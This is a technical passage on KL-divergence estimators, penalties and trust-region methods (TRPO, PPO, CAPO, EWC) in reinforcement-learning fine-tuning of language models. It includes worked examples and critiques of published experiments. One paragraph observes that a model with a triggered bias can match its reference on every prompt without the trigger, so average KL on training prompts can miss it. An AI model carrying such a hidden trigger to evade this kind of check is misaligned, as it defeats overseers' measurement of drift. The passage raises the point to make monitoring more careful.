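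Code can apply a penalty in two places. If it puts the estimate in the reward, it treats the estimate as a fixed number, and the policy-gradient step multiplies that number by ∇log policy. If it puts the estimate in the loss, it differentiates the estimate itself. For a single token and fresh samples, the average gradients are:

| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | ∇KL(policy‖reference) | zero |
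| k2 | neither KL's gradient | ∇KL(policy‖reference) |
| k3 | ∇KL(policy‖reference) − ∇KL(reference‖policy) | ∇KL(reference‖policy) |

k1 in the loss has no average effect, because its gradient is ∇log policy, which averages zero and does not contain the reference at all. It only adds noise. k2 in the loss has gradient ℓ∇log policy, exactly what k1 gives in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence for samples from the current policy, and recommend these two forms for penalising KL(policy‖reference).

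GRPO puts k3 in the loss. In the resulting gradient, ∇log policy has the coefficient 1 − w, whereas the correct coefficient is −log w. Liu and colleagues describe 1 − w as a first-order approximation of −log w, accurate when w is near 1. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that for each token, 1 − w gives the exact gradient of the other divergence, KL(reference‖policy). These descriptions agree because the two KL orders have the same quadratic approximation and therefore the same gradient to first order.

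The gradients differ greatly far from the reference. After the logit rise of 7, the correct gradient with respect to the rare token's logit is 1.75, while k3 in the loss gives 0.52, so it penalizes the new behaviour less than a third as strongly. For the nearly eliminated "Tuesday", k3 gives the larger gradient, with a size of 0.49 compared with 0.0009 for the correct one. On average, k3 in the loss does much more to restore the lost token, but nearly all of that effect comes from the one sample in 10,000 that contains it, which has a coefficient of about −4,900.

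k3 in the reward is worse than either. Its two gradients cancel to first order near the reference, so it barely resists small changes. Further away, it can reward drift. Policy B from the introduction has KL(policy‖reference) of 0.62 and KL(reference‖policy) of 1.57, a difference of −0.95. The difference is zero at the reference itself, so this penalty favours policy B over no change. It falls without limit as the policy eliminates a token that the reference uses.

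Several methods keep k3's value but correct its gradient. Shah and colleagues add k3 to both the reward and the loss, so the KL(reference‖policy) terms cancel. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) takes the value from k3 and the gradient from k2. Zhang and Ba multiply k3 by the ratio of the policy's probability to a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio equals 1, so the value does not change, but its derivative supplies the missing part of the gradient.

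### Single tokens and whole responses

For a response of many tokens, the same KL value can again have two different gradients. The token-level KLs add up to the KL of the whole response, but an early token also affects which contexts come later, and the gradient of a token-level penalty leaves out this effect.

Suppose the first token is A or B, and both models give each a probability of 0.5. After A their distributions are identical, and after B the KL between them is 1 nat. The sequence-level KL is 0.5 nats, and making B less likely would lower it. Its gradient with respect to B's logit is 0.25, but the token-level gradient for that logit is zero because both models have the same first-token distribution.

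Zhang and Ba write out the general case. A sequence-level penalty weights each token's ∇log policy by the sum of the log-ratios of that token and all later ones, while a token-level penalty weights it by that token's log-ratio alone.

Liu and colleagues prove that k2 in the loss is equivalent to k1 in the reward, but they treat a response as a single action, which limits where the result applies. The equivalence holds if code adds up the log-ratios over a response and squares the total. Token-level implementations square each token's log-ratio separately, so k2 gives the token-level gradient and no longer matches a reward penalty based on the whole response.

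### What the training tests found

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 7,300 mathematics prompts, with β = 0.5 and samples from the current policy. With k1 in the loss, the smaller model's training curves almost matched those from training without a penalty. The larger model drifted further from the reference late in training than it did without a penalty, which is consistent with the k1 term adding only noise. k2 in the loss kept both models closer to the reference than k3 did.

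But the tighter control did not improve scores. These are the averages for the larger model:

| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| No KL penalty | 41.4 | 54.1 |
| k1 in the loss | 41.8 | 51.5 |
| k2 in the loss | 29.6 | 24.5 |
| k3 in the loss | 31.4 | 25.5 |

Both working penalties hurt performance substantially at this β. The small gap between k2 and k3 is not good evidence for k3, because k2 let the model drift less at the same β.

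Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3, but not k2, in the reward and in the loss, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with β from 0.05 to 1. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, and putting k1 in the loss was unstable in several runs. The other two configurations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, were stable. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward scored higher than k3 in the loss. The relative gains on mathematics and college science questions were 6% and 19% for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In a shorter test with Qwen, every configuration with the correct sequence-level gradient beat k3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues recommend such configurations as the default.

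Zhang and Ba take a different view on long reasoning traces and agents. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty and a moving-average reference, averaged 10.6% over seven test sets. GRPO with a token-level penalty averaged 31.2%, or 34.8% with a moving-average reference. WARP is a different algorithm, so the difference between sequence-level and token-level penalties may not explain the whole gap.

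Response length may explain part of the disagreement. A sequence-level coefficient sums the noise from all later tokens, and Shah and colleagues capped responses at 1,024 tokens in their main mathematics runs. Neither group varied length alone, so it is still unclear which choice is better for long responses. On a code-reasoning task, Shah and colleagues got their best result with no KL penalty.

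### Samples from an older policy

The table of gradients assumes that the current policy wrote the samples. In practice, trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch, or generate text on separate machines whose weights lag behind. The average of k1 over text from an older policy is

KL(older‖reference) − KL(older‖policy).

This value falls as the policy moves further from the older policy, even if the policy is also moving away from the reference. If the batch was sampled from the reference, the first term is zero and the average is never positive. For the logit rise of 7, k1 then averages −0.73 and k3 averages 0.36, while the true KL(policy‖reference) is 2.92.

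This could explain a result in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) on diffusion language models, which fill in text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The KL estimate fell far below zero and the gradients grew uncontrollably with k1, but both stayed stable with k2.

An importance weight corrects the mean by multiplying each sample's contribution by the current policy's probability divided by the older policy's. In the example, the promoted token gets a weight of 523 and the other token 0.48. But the promoted token still appears only once in 1,000 samples, so a small batch can miss it. For a whole response, the weight is the product of the token weights. If the logarithms of 1,000 token weights vary independently with a standard deviation of only 0.05, the logarithm of their product has a standard deviation of 1.6.

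PPO with k1 in the reward already applies a weight and a clip to the penalty, because both are part of its reward term. Penalties in the loss usually lack them. Liu and colleagues propose this correction:

1. Differentiate the estimator with respect to the log-probability. This gives a coefficient of ℓ for k2 and 1 − w for k3.
2. Freeze the coefficient, and recompute it on each pass over the batch.
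3. Subtract β times the coefficient from the reward, before any normalisation that would change the meaning of β.
4. Apply PPO's importance ratio and clip to the result.

They also give a version with a separate KL term, but its published formula clips on the wrong side. It applies PPO's minimum to the KL term and then subtracts the result, so if an update has pushed an already over-represented token's probability ratio above the clipping band, the penalty no longer pushes it back down. Applying the minimum to −β times the coefficient fixes this.

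Clipping reduces noise but brings back some bias. Even an uncorrected penalty can be useful. In runs where generation lagged behind training, Shah and colleagues found that k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both prevented instability that appeared without a penalty, although neither had an unbiased gradient in that setting.

### Using more of the vocabulary

The sampled estimators use the probabilities of only one token at each position. Summing over the whole vocabulary gives the exact KL for that context. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) develops a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which replaces a sampled quantity with its exact average wherever that average is available. This removes the noise from sampling the next token, though noise from sampling the preceding text remains.

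The exact sum needs a lot of memory because current vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Zhang and Ba compute it only for the k most probable tokens (this k is a count, unrelated to k1, k2 and k3). They then draw one token from the rest of the vocabulary and multiply its log-ratio by the total probability of the tokens outside the top k. The resulting estimate is unbiased for any k.

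Without the extra token, the estimate can be badly wrong when k is small. For policy A, the two most probable tokens, "Monday" and "Tuesday", sum to −0.18, but the true KL is 0.46 because the missing "Sunday" contributes +0.64. With k = 32, Zhang and Ba found that the extra token made little difference in training, with an average score of 42.2% without it and 42.3% with it. Those runs penalised KL(reference‖policy) and took the list of tokens from the reference.

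A list of tokens taken from the policy includes those that training has made likely but can miss those it has made unlikely, while a list taken from the reference can miss the newly likely ones.

The gradient needs a separate correction, because a partial sum also penalises the total probability of the listed tokens. Removing this penalty gives the correct gradient for KL(policy‖reference), but Zhang and Ba's search agent scored 42.5% when they deliberately kept it to encourage variety and 36.4% when they removed it. An unbiased gradient follows the chosen objective accurately, but that objective may not give the best model.

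### Which prompts the average covers

A KL figure is an average over a set of prompts and the contexts that follow them. Its size also depends on whether the code sums or averages the log-ratios across tokens. The sample code in Lambert's chapter *Regularization* sums them over each response. Other code divides by the number of tokens, so a reported 0.003 nats per token is 3 nats over a 1,000-token response.

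Large changes on rare prompts are easy to miss. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 triggers a change of 5 nats. This adds only 0.0005 nats to the average, and a sample of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of including no such prompt. Even if 3,000 random prompts show no change, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of prompts affected is still about one in 1,000. Better estimators don't help, because they only reduce the noise on the prompts in the sample.

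During training, KL is normally measured on the training prompts, so a small value is not direct evidence that the model has changed little on other prompts. For example, a model with a triggered bias can match the reference exactly on every prompt without the trigger. Lambert reports a strong correlation between KL on new-task prompts and forgetting of old tasks. That result is evidence about average performance on the old tasks in that study, and it doesn't limit how much the model could change on a different kind of request.

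To measure drift outside the training prompts, a trainer needs other prompts and new responses to them. Shah and colleagues did this for checkpoints they had trained on mathematics, using both biology questions and mathematics test problems. KL(reference‖policy) was lower for checkpoints trained with k3 in the loss than for those trained with k1 in the reward, as the gradients would suggest, although k1 in the reward had given better scores.

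Which divergence the average log-ratio estimates depends on which model generated the responses. Samples from the policy are used to estimate KL(policy‖reference), and samples from the reference are used to estimate KL(reference‖policy). SFT data usually come from neither model, and the average log-ratio on SFT training text is the amount by which training has lowered the loss on that text.

KL(reference‖policy) can reveal much more than KL(policy‖reference) about changes in behaviour that the trainer wants to preserve. Suppose the reference refused a type of request half the time and the policy now refuses it once in 10,000 attempts. If we consider only whether each response is a refusal, KL(policy‖reference) is 0.69 nats and KL(reference‖policy) is 3.9 nats.

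## Keeping a single update within its KL budget

The estimators in the previous section compare the log-probabilities of two existing models, so they can measure an update's KL divergence only after the optimiser has made the update. Choosing an update in advance requires predicting its KL divergence, which a trainer can do with the quadratic approximation.

### The natural-gradient step

Let g be the gradient of the training objective at the old weights. For a small weight change Δθ, the objective rises by about gᵀΔθ. If the update may cost at most δ nats, the best step under both approximations solves

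maximise gᵀΔθ subject to ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ δ.

The gain is linear, so going further in a useful direction always gains more, and the best step spends the whole budget. At that step, g must be proportional to FΔθ, the gradient of the constraint, because otherwise a small move along the edge of the budget would raise the gain. Writing g = λFΔθ gives Δθ = F⁻¹g/λ, and substituting this into the constraint fixes λ. The result is

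Δθ = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g,

with a predicted gain of √(2δ gᵀF⁻¹g). The vector F⁻¹g is the natural gradient. As Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, point out, limiting ½‖Δθ‖² instead would give the ordinary gradient.

In the two-token example, if one token earns A more reward than the other, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to its logit is p(1−p)A. The natural gradient divides this by the curvature, p(1−p), which leaves A. It therefore moves a rare token's logit as far as a common token's when the reward gap is the same, whereas the ordinary gradient barely moves the rare token's logit. The natural gradient thus speeds up learning of rare good behaviour, but the quadratic approximation is least reliable for rare tokens.

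F is far too large to store or invert, even for a small network. TRPO therefore uses the conjugate gradient algorithm, which solves Fx = g using only products of F with a vector. Each product requires multiplying by the Jacobian J, the covariance matrix of the outputs, and Jᵀ, in that order. Schulman's group found ten iterations sufficient, and computing the products on 10% of the data reduced their total computation to about that of one ordinary gradient.

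### Why TRPO measures the KL as well

Suppose an update changes only the logit of a token with probability 0.001, and the KL budget δ is 0.01, the value used in all of the TRPO paper's experiments. Under the quadratic rule, the largest allowed logit shift s satisfies ½ × 0.001 × 0.999 × s² = 0.01, so s is about 4.47.

| Logit shift | Predicted KL | True KL(old‖new) | True KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|
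| +4.47 | 0.010 | 0.079 | 0.278 |
| +2.24 | 0.0025 | 0.0061 | 0.0125 |
| −4.47 | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.0009 |

The full step produces a KL divergence nearly eight times the budget. Halving the step reduces KL(old‖new), the divergence that TRPO limits, to about 0.006. KL(new‖old) is still above 0.01, so keeping one divergence within a budget does not guarantee that the other is within it too.

TRPO makes this repair with a backtracking line search. It tries the full natural-gradient step, then computes the KL and the surrogate objective on the batch without Taylor approximations. The surrogate objective is the average, over the old policy's samples, of the probability ratio times the advantage (how much better an action did than expected). If the KL exceeds δ or the surrogate has not improved, TRPO shortens the step by a fixed factor and tries again. If no trial passes, it keeps the old policy,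 as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes. Schulman and colleagues found that without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps large enough to ruin the policy.

The search can only shorten a step. In the last row of the table, the quadratic value is too high, so TRPO would accept the step with about two thirds of the KL budget unused. This slows learning a little, which is much less serious than underestimating the KL.

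The experiments covered simulated robots and Atari games, with policies of at most 33,500 weights. The main comparison was between TRPO and an older natural-gradient method that multiplies F⁻¹g by a fixed number instead of enforcing a KL limit at each update. TRPO solved every locomotion task, but the older method failed to make the hopping and walking robots move forward, even with the best multiplier from a sweep.

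The measured KL is still only an average over the contexts in the batch. The theory behind TRPO limits the largest KL in any state, and *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) lists the switch to the mean among the approximations that practical versions make. Schulman and colleagues could test the largest-KL version only on a pole-balancing problem, where it had a similar effect to the average-KL version but learned somewhat more slowly. The difference could matter more for a language model, because the average can be small even when there are large changes at a few positions.

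### Damping

F usually has directions with little or no curvature. For instance, adding the same constant to every logit in a context changes no probabilities. If any direction has zero curvature, F has no inverse, and in nearly flat directions a little sampling noise in g can produce a huge step. The usual remedy is damping, which replaces F with F + cI, where I is the identity matrix and c is a small positive number. Damping hardly changes the step in directions with curvature far above c, while in directions with curvature far below c the step is roughly proportional to the ordinary gradient.

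If the damped matrix also sets the step length, the rule becomes ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ + ½c‖Δθ‖² ≤ δ, so the weights can move at most √(2δ/c). This helps with the remainder from the earlier derivation, which is cubic in that distance. Treating the logit as the weight, the rare token gives:

| Damping c | Logit shift allowed | True KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 0.079 |
| 0.001 | 3.16 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 1.35 | 0.0015 |
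| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.0001 |

With the smallest amount of damping, the true KL is still nearly twice the budget, while the largest amount leaves about 99% of the budget unused. A suitable c depends on the scale of the weights and on how rare the affected tokens are, so damping can complement measuring the KL but cannot replace it.

### What PPO's clipping leaves unbounded

PPO drops F and the line search. For each sampled token it maximises

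min(r·A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A),

where r is the token's new probability divided by its old one, A is its advantage, and ε is often 0.2. When A is positive, raising r above 1+ε gains nothing more, and when A is negative, the same holds for lowering r below 1−ε. The clip involves no divergence at all, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

A fixed ratio corresponds to very different amounts of KL. In a two-token context, raising a token's probability by a factor of 1.2 costs:

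| Old probability | New probability | KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.00002 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.176 |

Clipping thus constrains rare tokens very tightly and likely ones loosely. The change in the last row stays inside the band, but its KL is nearly 18 times TRPO's budget.

Ratios can also easily leave the band. All ratios equal 1 at the start of a batch, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient step, however large, and a run that takes one step per batch never clips. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) explains that later steps may not correct an overshoot because the clipped term has no gradient outside the band to pull the ratio back. Updates for other tokens can push the ratio further out, since all tokens share the same weights.

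PPO's objective includes probability ratios only for tokens that the old policy sampled. Suppose the batch contains "Monday" in the three-token context, and the update keeps its probability at 0.50 but cuts "Tuesday" from 0.49 to 0.0001 and raises "Sunday" from 0.01 to 0.4999. The only ratio PPO computes is 1, while KL(old‖new) is 4.1 nats. In long responses, almost every context occurs only once in a batch, so PPO computes a ratio there for only one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more.

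*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proposes a variant that clips when the KL in a context exceeds a limit, regardless of the sampled token's ratio. This would catch the "Tuesday" case, but it requires computing the KL over the whole vocabulary. Clipping also only stops the objective from rewarding further movement, so a single large step can still exceed the limit.

### Early measurements on simulated robots

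*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) tested how well these limits hold in practice. It trained a simulated humanoid with TRPO, PPO and PPO-M, a version of PPO without the usual implementation extras, and every 25 steps it recorded the largest ratio and the KL between successive policies. All three methods repeatedly exceeded the ratio limit, including the two that clip, but they kept the mean KL small. TRPO's KL limit in those runs was 0.07. The results were similar on states that the update had not used.

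Both findings can be true because the largest ratio comes from a single action, whereas the mean KL averages over all states. But clipping alone may not explain the small KL. PPO-M and full PPO use the same clipped objective, yet the KL rose during training in PPO-M, while in full PPO it peaked halfway through and then fell. Some of the control over step size must therefore have come from the extras in full PPO.

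The 2025 paper on value estimation found that with only one pass over each batch, both PPO and a plain policy gradient without clipping stay within the ratio limit. It also disputes a close link between enforcing a trust region and improving the policy. When auditing a run, it is safer to conclude that the clipping setting doesn't show what values the ratios or the KL reached. These experiments used small networks with continuous actions, and their KL values don't carry over to a softmax over a large vocabulary.

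### Long responses

A per-token limit allows a much larger change over a whole response. In a 1,000-token response, a budget of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats, and token probability ratios of 1.01, well inside PPO's clipping range, multiply to about 21,000.

The clip can apply to the whole response instead. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) write PPO this way in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* and bound the difference between its gradient and the gradient of the expected reward. The bound is proportional to the response length, the largest norm of the Jacobian, and the total variation distance between the old and new policies (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability), and inversely proportional to the clipping width. It is zero at the start of each batch, when the two policies are identical. After a change of 10 nats per response,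 the total variation can be close to its maximum of 1, so the bound guarantees very little.

Guarantees of improvement suffer even more from length. For responses of T tokens, Melo and colleagues prove that the true objective is at least the surrogate minus C√KL, where KL is the average per token and

C = T √((T−1)(2T−1)/3) × the largest advantage.

C grows with the square of the length. At T = 1,024, the maximum in their experiments, it is about 856,000 times the largest advantage. The average KL would have to be below about 1.4 × 10⁻¹² nats per token for the subtracted term to be smaller than a single advantage. TRPO's theory has the same weakness. Its penalty coefficient is 4γ/(1−γ)² times the largest advantage, where γ is the discount on later rewards, or 39,600 times at γ = 0.99. Schulman and colleagues found that such a coefficient would make steps far too small, so they replaced the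 penalty with the limit δ. Any δ large enough to be useful for long responses is therefore chosen empirically, without a proof to justify it.

### CAPO

TRPO itself is impractical for large language models. Conjugate gradients keep five vectors as long as the list of weights, which for 7 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Each iteration costs about as much as a backward pass, and each trial in the line search needs a forward pass over the batch. Melo's group designed Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO) as a cheaper substitute. It predicts the cost of an update from the last layer alone, and leaves out tokens where TRPO would shorten the step:

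1. For each sampled token, compute the gradient of the last-layer weights, A(e − p) ⊗ h. Here e marks the sampled token, p is the vector of probabilities and h is the vector of features.
2. Apply a copy of the Adam optimiser's rule to get the last-layer step that this token would cause.
3. Predict the KL of that step with the quadratic form, and the change in the objective with a second-order expansion.
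4. Discard the token if either prediction falls outside its limits.
5. Make an ordinary GRPO update of the whole network with the remaining tokens.

The token-level prediction differs from the exact quadratic form because it estimates F from the same single token. With plain gradient steps, the predicted KL is ½α²A²‖h‖⁴‖e − p‖⁴, where α is the learning rate. In a two-token context, this is about 10,000 times larger for a sampled token of probability 0.001 than for one of probability 0.9, given the same advantage and features. The exact F would give the rare token almost no weight. CAPO therefore tends to discard surprising tokens with large advantages, which are the tokens most likely to cause the errors in the tables above. The formula is only a guide to the main experiments, because Adam rescales each weight's step. However, CAPO performed similarly with either optimiser model.

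The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset for 100 updates, with a reward for correct answers, no KL penalty, and five random seeds. The standard GRPO setup used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1,152 responses per update. The aggressive setup used a learning rate five times higher and only 96 responses per update. In the aggressive setup, GRPO and two related methods, Dr.GRPO and REINFORCE, learned quickly at first but then collapsed to well below the untrained model's accuracy. CAPO remained stable with the same settings. It discarded about 8% of tokens at its peak early in training and under 2% later. Its extra computation took less than 3% of the time per update.

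Compared with standard GRPO, CAPO needed up to 30 times fewer responses on MATH and 9 times fewer on the average of eight test sets. Part of those savings came from the aggressive settings, which made every method learn faster per response, and part came from the filter, which kept the run from collapsing under them. Adding the filter to Dr.GRPO and REINFORCE also prevented their collapse, but only when the step prediction imitated Adam. A control that discards the same share of tokens, either at random or starting with the least probable, would help show how much the curvature calculation contributes.

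The theorem behind CAPO does not cover these runs. It requires each accepted piece of the batch to have a predicted gain above a positive threshold, but the code accepts any prediction between −δ_H and +δ_H, including small predicted losses. The theorem also assumes that the cubic terms are negligible.

### Clipping and KL penalties in the same setup

CAPO's main runs made one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect. To test clipping, Melo and colleagues reused each batch two or five times. The standard clipping width of 0.2 did not prevent collapse. Smaller widths made training more stable but lowered accuracy, and this trade-off worsened with more reuse.

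A KL penalty towards the initial model did little better. Only the strongest setting, β = 1.0, helped prevent collapse, and it also reduced accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the penalty limits total drift, which can be small even when a single update is too large.

The penalty also produced very large gradients. The paper's explanation is that the log-ratio grows without limit as the reference model's probability approaches zero. But it grows slowly, and a token to which the reference gives a probability of one in a million has a log-ratio of at most 13.8. If the code used k3 in the loss, as GRPO normally does, a more likely source is tokens that the policy has nearly stopped producing. Their coefficient was about −4,900 in the earlier "Tuesday" example. Limiting the gradient's overall size afterwards doesn't help much, because one such token can still determine its direction.

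### Whether the cubic term is negligible

To judge whether Melo and colleagues were right to drop the cubic term, one would compare predicted with measured KL. Their appendix does so, but only by Spearman correlation, which measures how well two quantities agree in rank:

| Prediction | GRPO updates | CAPO updates |
|---|---|---|
| Per token | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Whole batch | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Multiplying every prediction by 100 would leave these correlations unchanged, so they cannot show whether the predictions have the right size. The correlations are also moderate, possibly because of noise in the measured KL, the higher-order terms, or the omission of every layer but the last.

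The error of the quadratic form varies between updates, as the earlier two-token table showed. This undermines the paper's argument that CAPO needs only the right ranking because a trainer can rescale the threshold to correct a constant error. With the exact F, a threshold of 0.05 would accept a rise of 7 in the rare token's logit and reject a rise of 1 for a token with probability 0.5, although the first change produces six times as much KL. CAPO's single-token version would probably reject the first change, but only if the batch contained the rare token.

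The thresholds are further evidence that the predictions are not KL values in nats, because a true KL budget would mean the same thing for all three methods. After manual tuning, the limit on predicted KL was 10⁻⁴ for CAPO, 10⁻³ for the Dr.GRPO version and 10⁻⁵ for the REINFORCE version.

Direct measurements support CAPO as a practical control on step size. The sampled KL between successive policies often spiked under GRPO but stayed small under CAPO. Testing the claim about the cubic term would require comparing predicted and measured KL in nats on the same contexts, with F and the step covering every layer that the update changes. A trainer who only needs to enforce a budget can skip the prediction and instead keep a copy of the old weights, measure KL(old‖new) after the optimiser's step, and shorten or undo the step if the KL is too large. This uses TRPO's line search without its conjugate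 gradients and needs one extra forward pass per trial.

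## How many small updates add up

Measuring the KL after each step, and undoing any step whose KL is too large, keeps every update small. But a fine-tune can contain thousands of updates, and their combined effect depends on whether they move the policy in the same direction.

### Adding up steps under a constant Fisher matrix

Suppose that F stays constant and that each of n updates d₁, …, dₙ costs the same KL, κ = ½ dᵢᵀFdᵢ. The quadratic value for the whole run is then

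½ (Σdᵢ)ᵀF(Σdᵢ) = nκ + Σ dᵢᵀFdⱼ,

where the last sum runs over pairs of different updates. If c is the average cosine between updates, with F defining the inner product, the total is nκ[1 + (n−1)c]. For 1,000 updates of 0.00001 nats each:

| Average cosine | Total KL, nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 |

Under the quadratic approximation, the total KL divergence from n updates of equal size grows in proportion to n if the updates are uncorrelated and to n² if they are aligned. Even a slight correlation matters when there are many updates. With 1,000 of them, an average pairwise cosine of 0.01 makes the total about 11 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

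Ordinary cosines between weight changes can miss this alignment. If two weights add to the same logit, increasing one and then the other gives two updates that are orthogonal in weight space, but both raise that logit, so their cosine under F is 1.

Optimisers also add correlation between updates. Adam averages recent gradients, usually with a weight of 0.9 on the previous average. Even if the gradients of different batches are independent, updates k steps apart have a correlation of about 0.9ᵏ. This correlation multiplies the total KL by about 1.9/0.1 = 19, from 0.01 to 0.19 nats.

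### When the curvature moves

Once F changes, the sum of the steps no longer matches the quadratic value for the whole run. A step of κ nats has length √(2κ), measured with the current F, so a step of 0.00001 nats has length 0.0045. In a two-token context, raising a token's probability from p to q requires a total length of 2 arcsin√q − 2 arcsin√p. This never exceeds π, so about 700 aligned steps can raise a token's probability from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

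| Token's probability | Updates needed | Quadratic value, F at the start | Updates² × κ | KL(old‖new) | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 31 | 0.0027 | 0.0096 | 0.0067 | 0.014 |
| 0.001 to 0.5 | 337 | 0.024 | 1.14 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.001 to 0.999 | 674 | 0.095 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Every update in the table is well inside the range where the quadratic approximation is accurate. But in the last row, the quadratic value computed with F from the starting weights is too low by a factor of more than 70. Updating F at every step makes the total much more accurate, though still not correct.

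Small updates can add up to a large change sooner when the KL divergence is averaged over contexts. If each update changes only the same one context in 1,000, an average KL divergence of 0.00001 nats per update allows 0.01 nats in that context, and about eleven such updates can raise a token's probability there from 0.001 to 0.5.

With a constant F, √KL is proportional to the length of the weight change, so it behaves like a distance. It is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Neither property holds for large changes. For example, if three successive policies give a token probabilities of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.5, √KL(later‖earlier) is 0.38 between the first and second and 0.91 between the second and third. These sum to 1.30, but √KL between the first and third is 1.66. The sum of √KL between successive checkpoints is therefore not an upper bound on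 √KL between the first and last.

Unlike KL divergence, total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the total change is at most the sum of the changes at each step. Pinsker's inequality limits each step's change to √(KL/2). With steps of 0.00001 nats, the sum of these limits reaches 1, the largest possible distance, after about 447 steps. Beyond that, the sum no longer limits how far the model can be from its starting point.

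### Penalties anchored at the starting weights

One way to control the total is the weight penalty from the introduction, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who proposed it in 2017, add

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

to the loss. Here θᵢ⁰ is a weight's starting value, Fᵢ is its entry on the diagonal of F, and λ sets the strength. Because the penalty grows with the square of the net change, a thousand aligned steps cost a million times as much as one.

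With the full matrix, the penalty would equal λ times the quadratic approximation to KL(reference‖policy) on the data used to compute F. Keeping only the diagonal adds an error. Suppose two weights add to the logit of a token with probability one half.

| Change in the two weights | EWC charge, λ = 1 | Full quadratic value | True KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| +1 and −1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

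EWC gives the same penalty to a change that has no effect as to one that produces a KL divergence of 0.43 nats. If m weights all move one logit in the same direction, EWC's diagonal penalty is m times smaller than the full quadratic value.

Rare tokens are a bigger problem for the quadratic approximation. When the logit of the token that starts at probability 0.001 rises by 7, the quadratic penalty's gradient back towards the reference is only 0.007, because F still has its starting value. The gradient of the true KL(reference‖policy) is 0.52, about 74 times larger.

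EWC can fail even more badly with low-rank adapters. In the earlier toy model, the logit is ab, and training starts at a = 1 and b = 0. The diagonal Fisher entry for a is zero there, so EWC does not penalize changes in a. Moving to a = 10 and b = 1 raises the logit to 10 and produces a KL divergence of 4.3 nats, but the EWC penalty is only 0.125. Computing F and the penalty on the merged weight matrix, instead of on the two factors, removes this particular error.

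A penalty computed on outputs avoids all these approximations. It compares the two models' actual probabilities, so it responds to a large change in a rare token's probability whatever F was at the start. Its disadvantage is that it normally covers only the training prompts. With EWC, a trainer can compute F on examples of the behaviour to preserve, store it, and apply the penalty without those examples. If the examples are still available, an output penalty on their prompts is safer for large changes.

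### Letting the reference follow the policy

Both kinds of anchor eventually limit the policy's improvement, so Zhang and Ba replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's weights. At each update, the anchor's new weights are η times its old weights plus 1 − η times the current policy's weights.

Let δ be the policy's lead over the anchor, α the learning rate and g the reward gradient. Under the quadratic approximation, the gradient of the penalty is βFδ, so

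next δ = (η − αβF)δ + αg.

In a direction where F has eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the old lead by η − αβλ. The lead is stable if αβλ stays below 1 + η, though it overshoots and oscillates when αβλ is above η. If g and F stay fixed, the lead settles at αg/(1 − η + αβλ), with g now the gradient's component in that direction. Summing over directions gives the quasi-steady KL between policy and anchor:

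KL ≈ (α²/2) Σ λg² / (1 − η + αβλ)².

After this KL settles, the policy and the anchor both keep moving by (1 − η)δ per step. The next table compares η = 0.99 with a fixed reference. It gives the lead in multiples of αg, the step the policy would take without a penalty.

| αβλ | Final lead, fixed reference | Final lead, η = 0.99 | Speed kept, η = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 91 | 91% |

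With a fixed reference, the speed eventually falls to zero in both rows. A moving anchor still slows movement where the curvature is high, but has little effect where the curvature is low. Directions that promote rare tokens start out with low curvature, so they are among the directions it restrains least.

The KL the training code reports can therefore stay constant during a long drift. If it settles at 0.01 nats with η = 0.99, the policy moves ten times its lead over the next 1,000 steps, and the quadratic formula gives a KL of 1 nat for that move. Over 10,000 steps the formula gives 100 nats, which is far outside the range where it is accurate.

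The steady state is an idealisation, because reaching it in flat directions would require g and F to stay nearly constant for about 1,000 training steps. The lead takes about 100 anchor updates to settle in those directions, and the experiments updated the anchor once every ten steps. The analysis also assumes plain gradient steps, while the experiments used Adam. The formula is more useful for understanding how the settings interact than for predicting a KL in nats. For example, raising η increases the KL from the anchor unless the trainer also raises β or lowers α.

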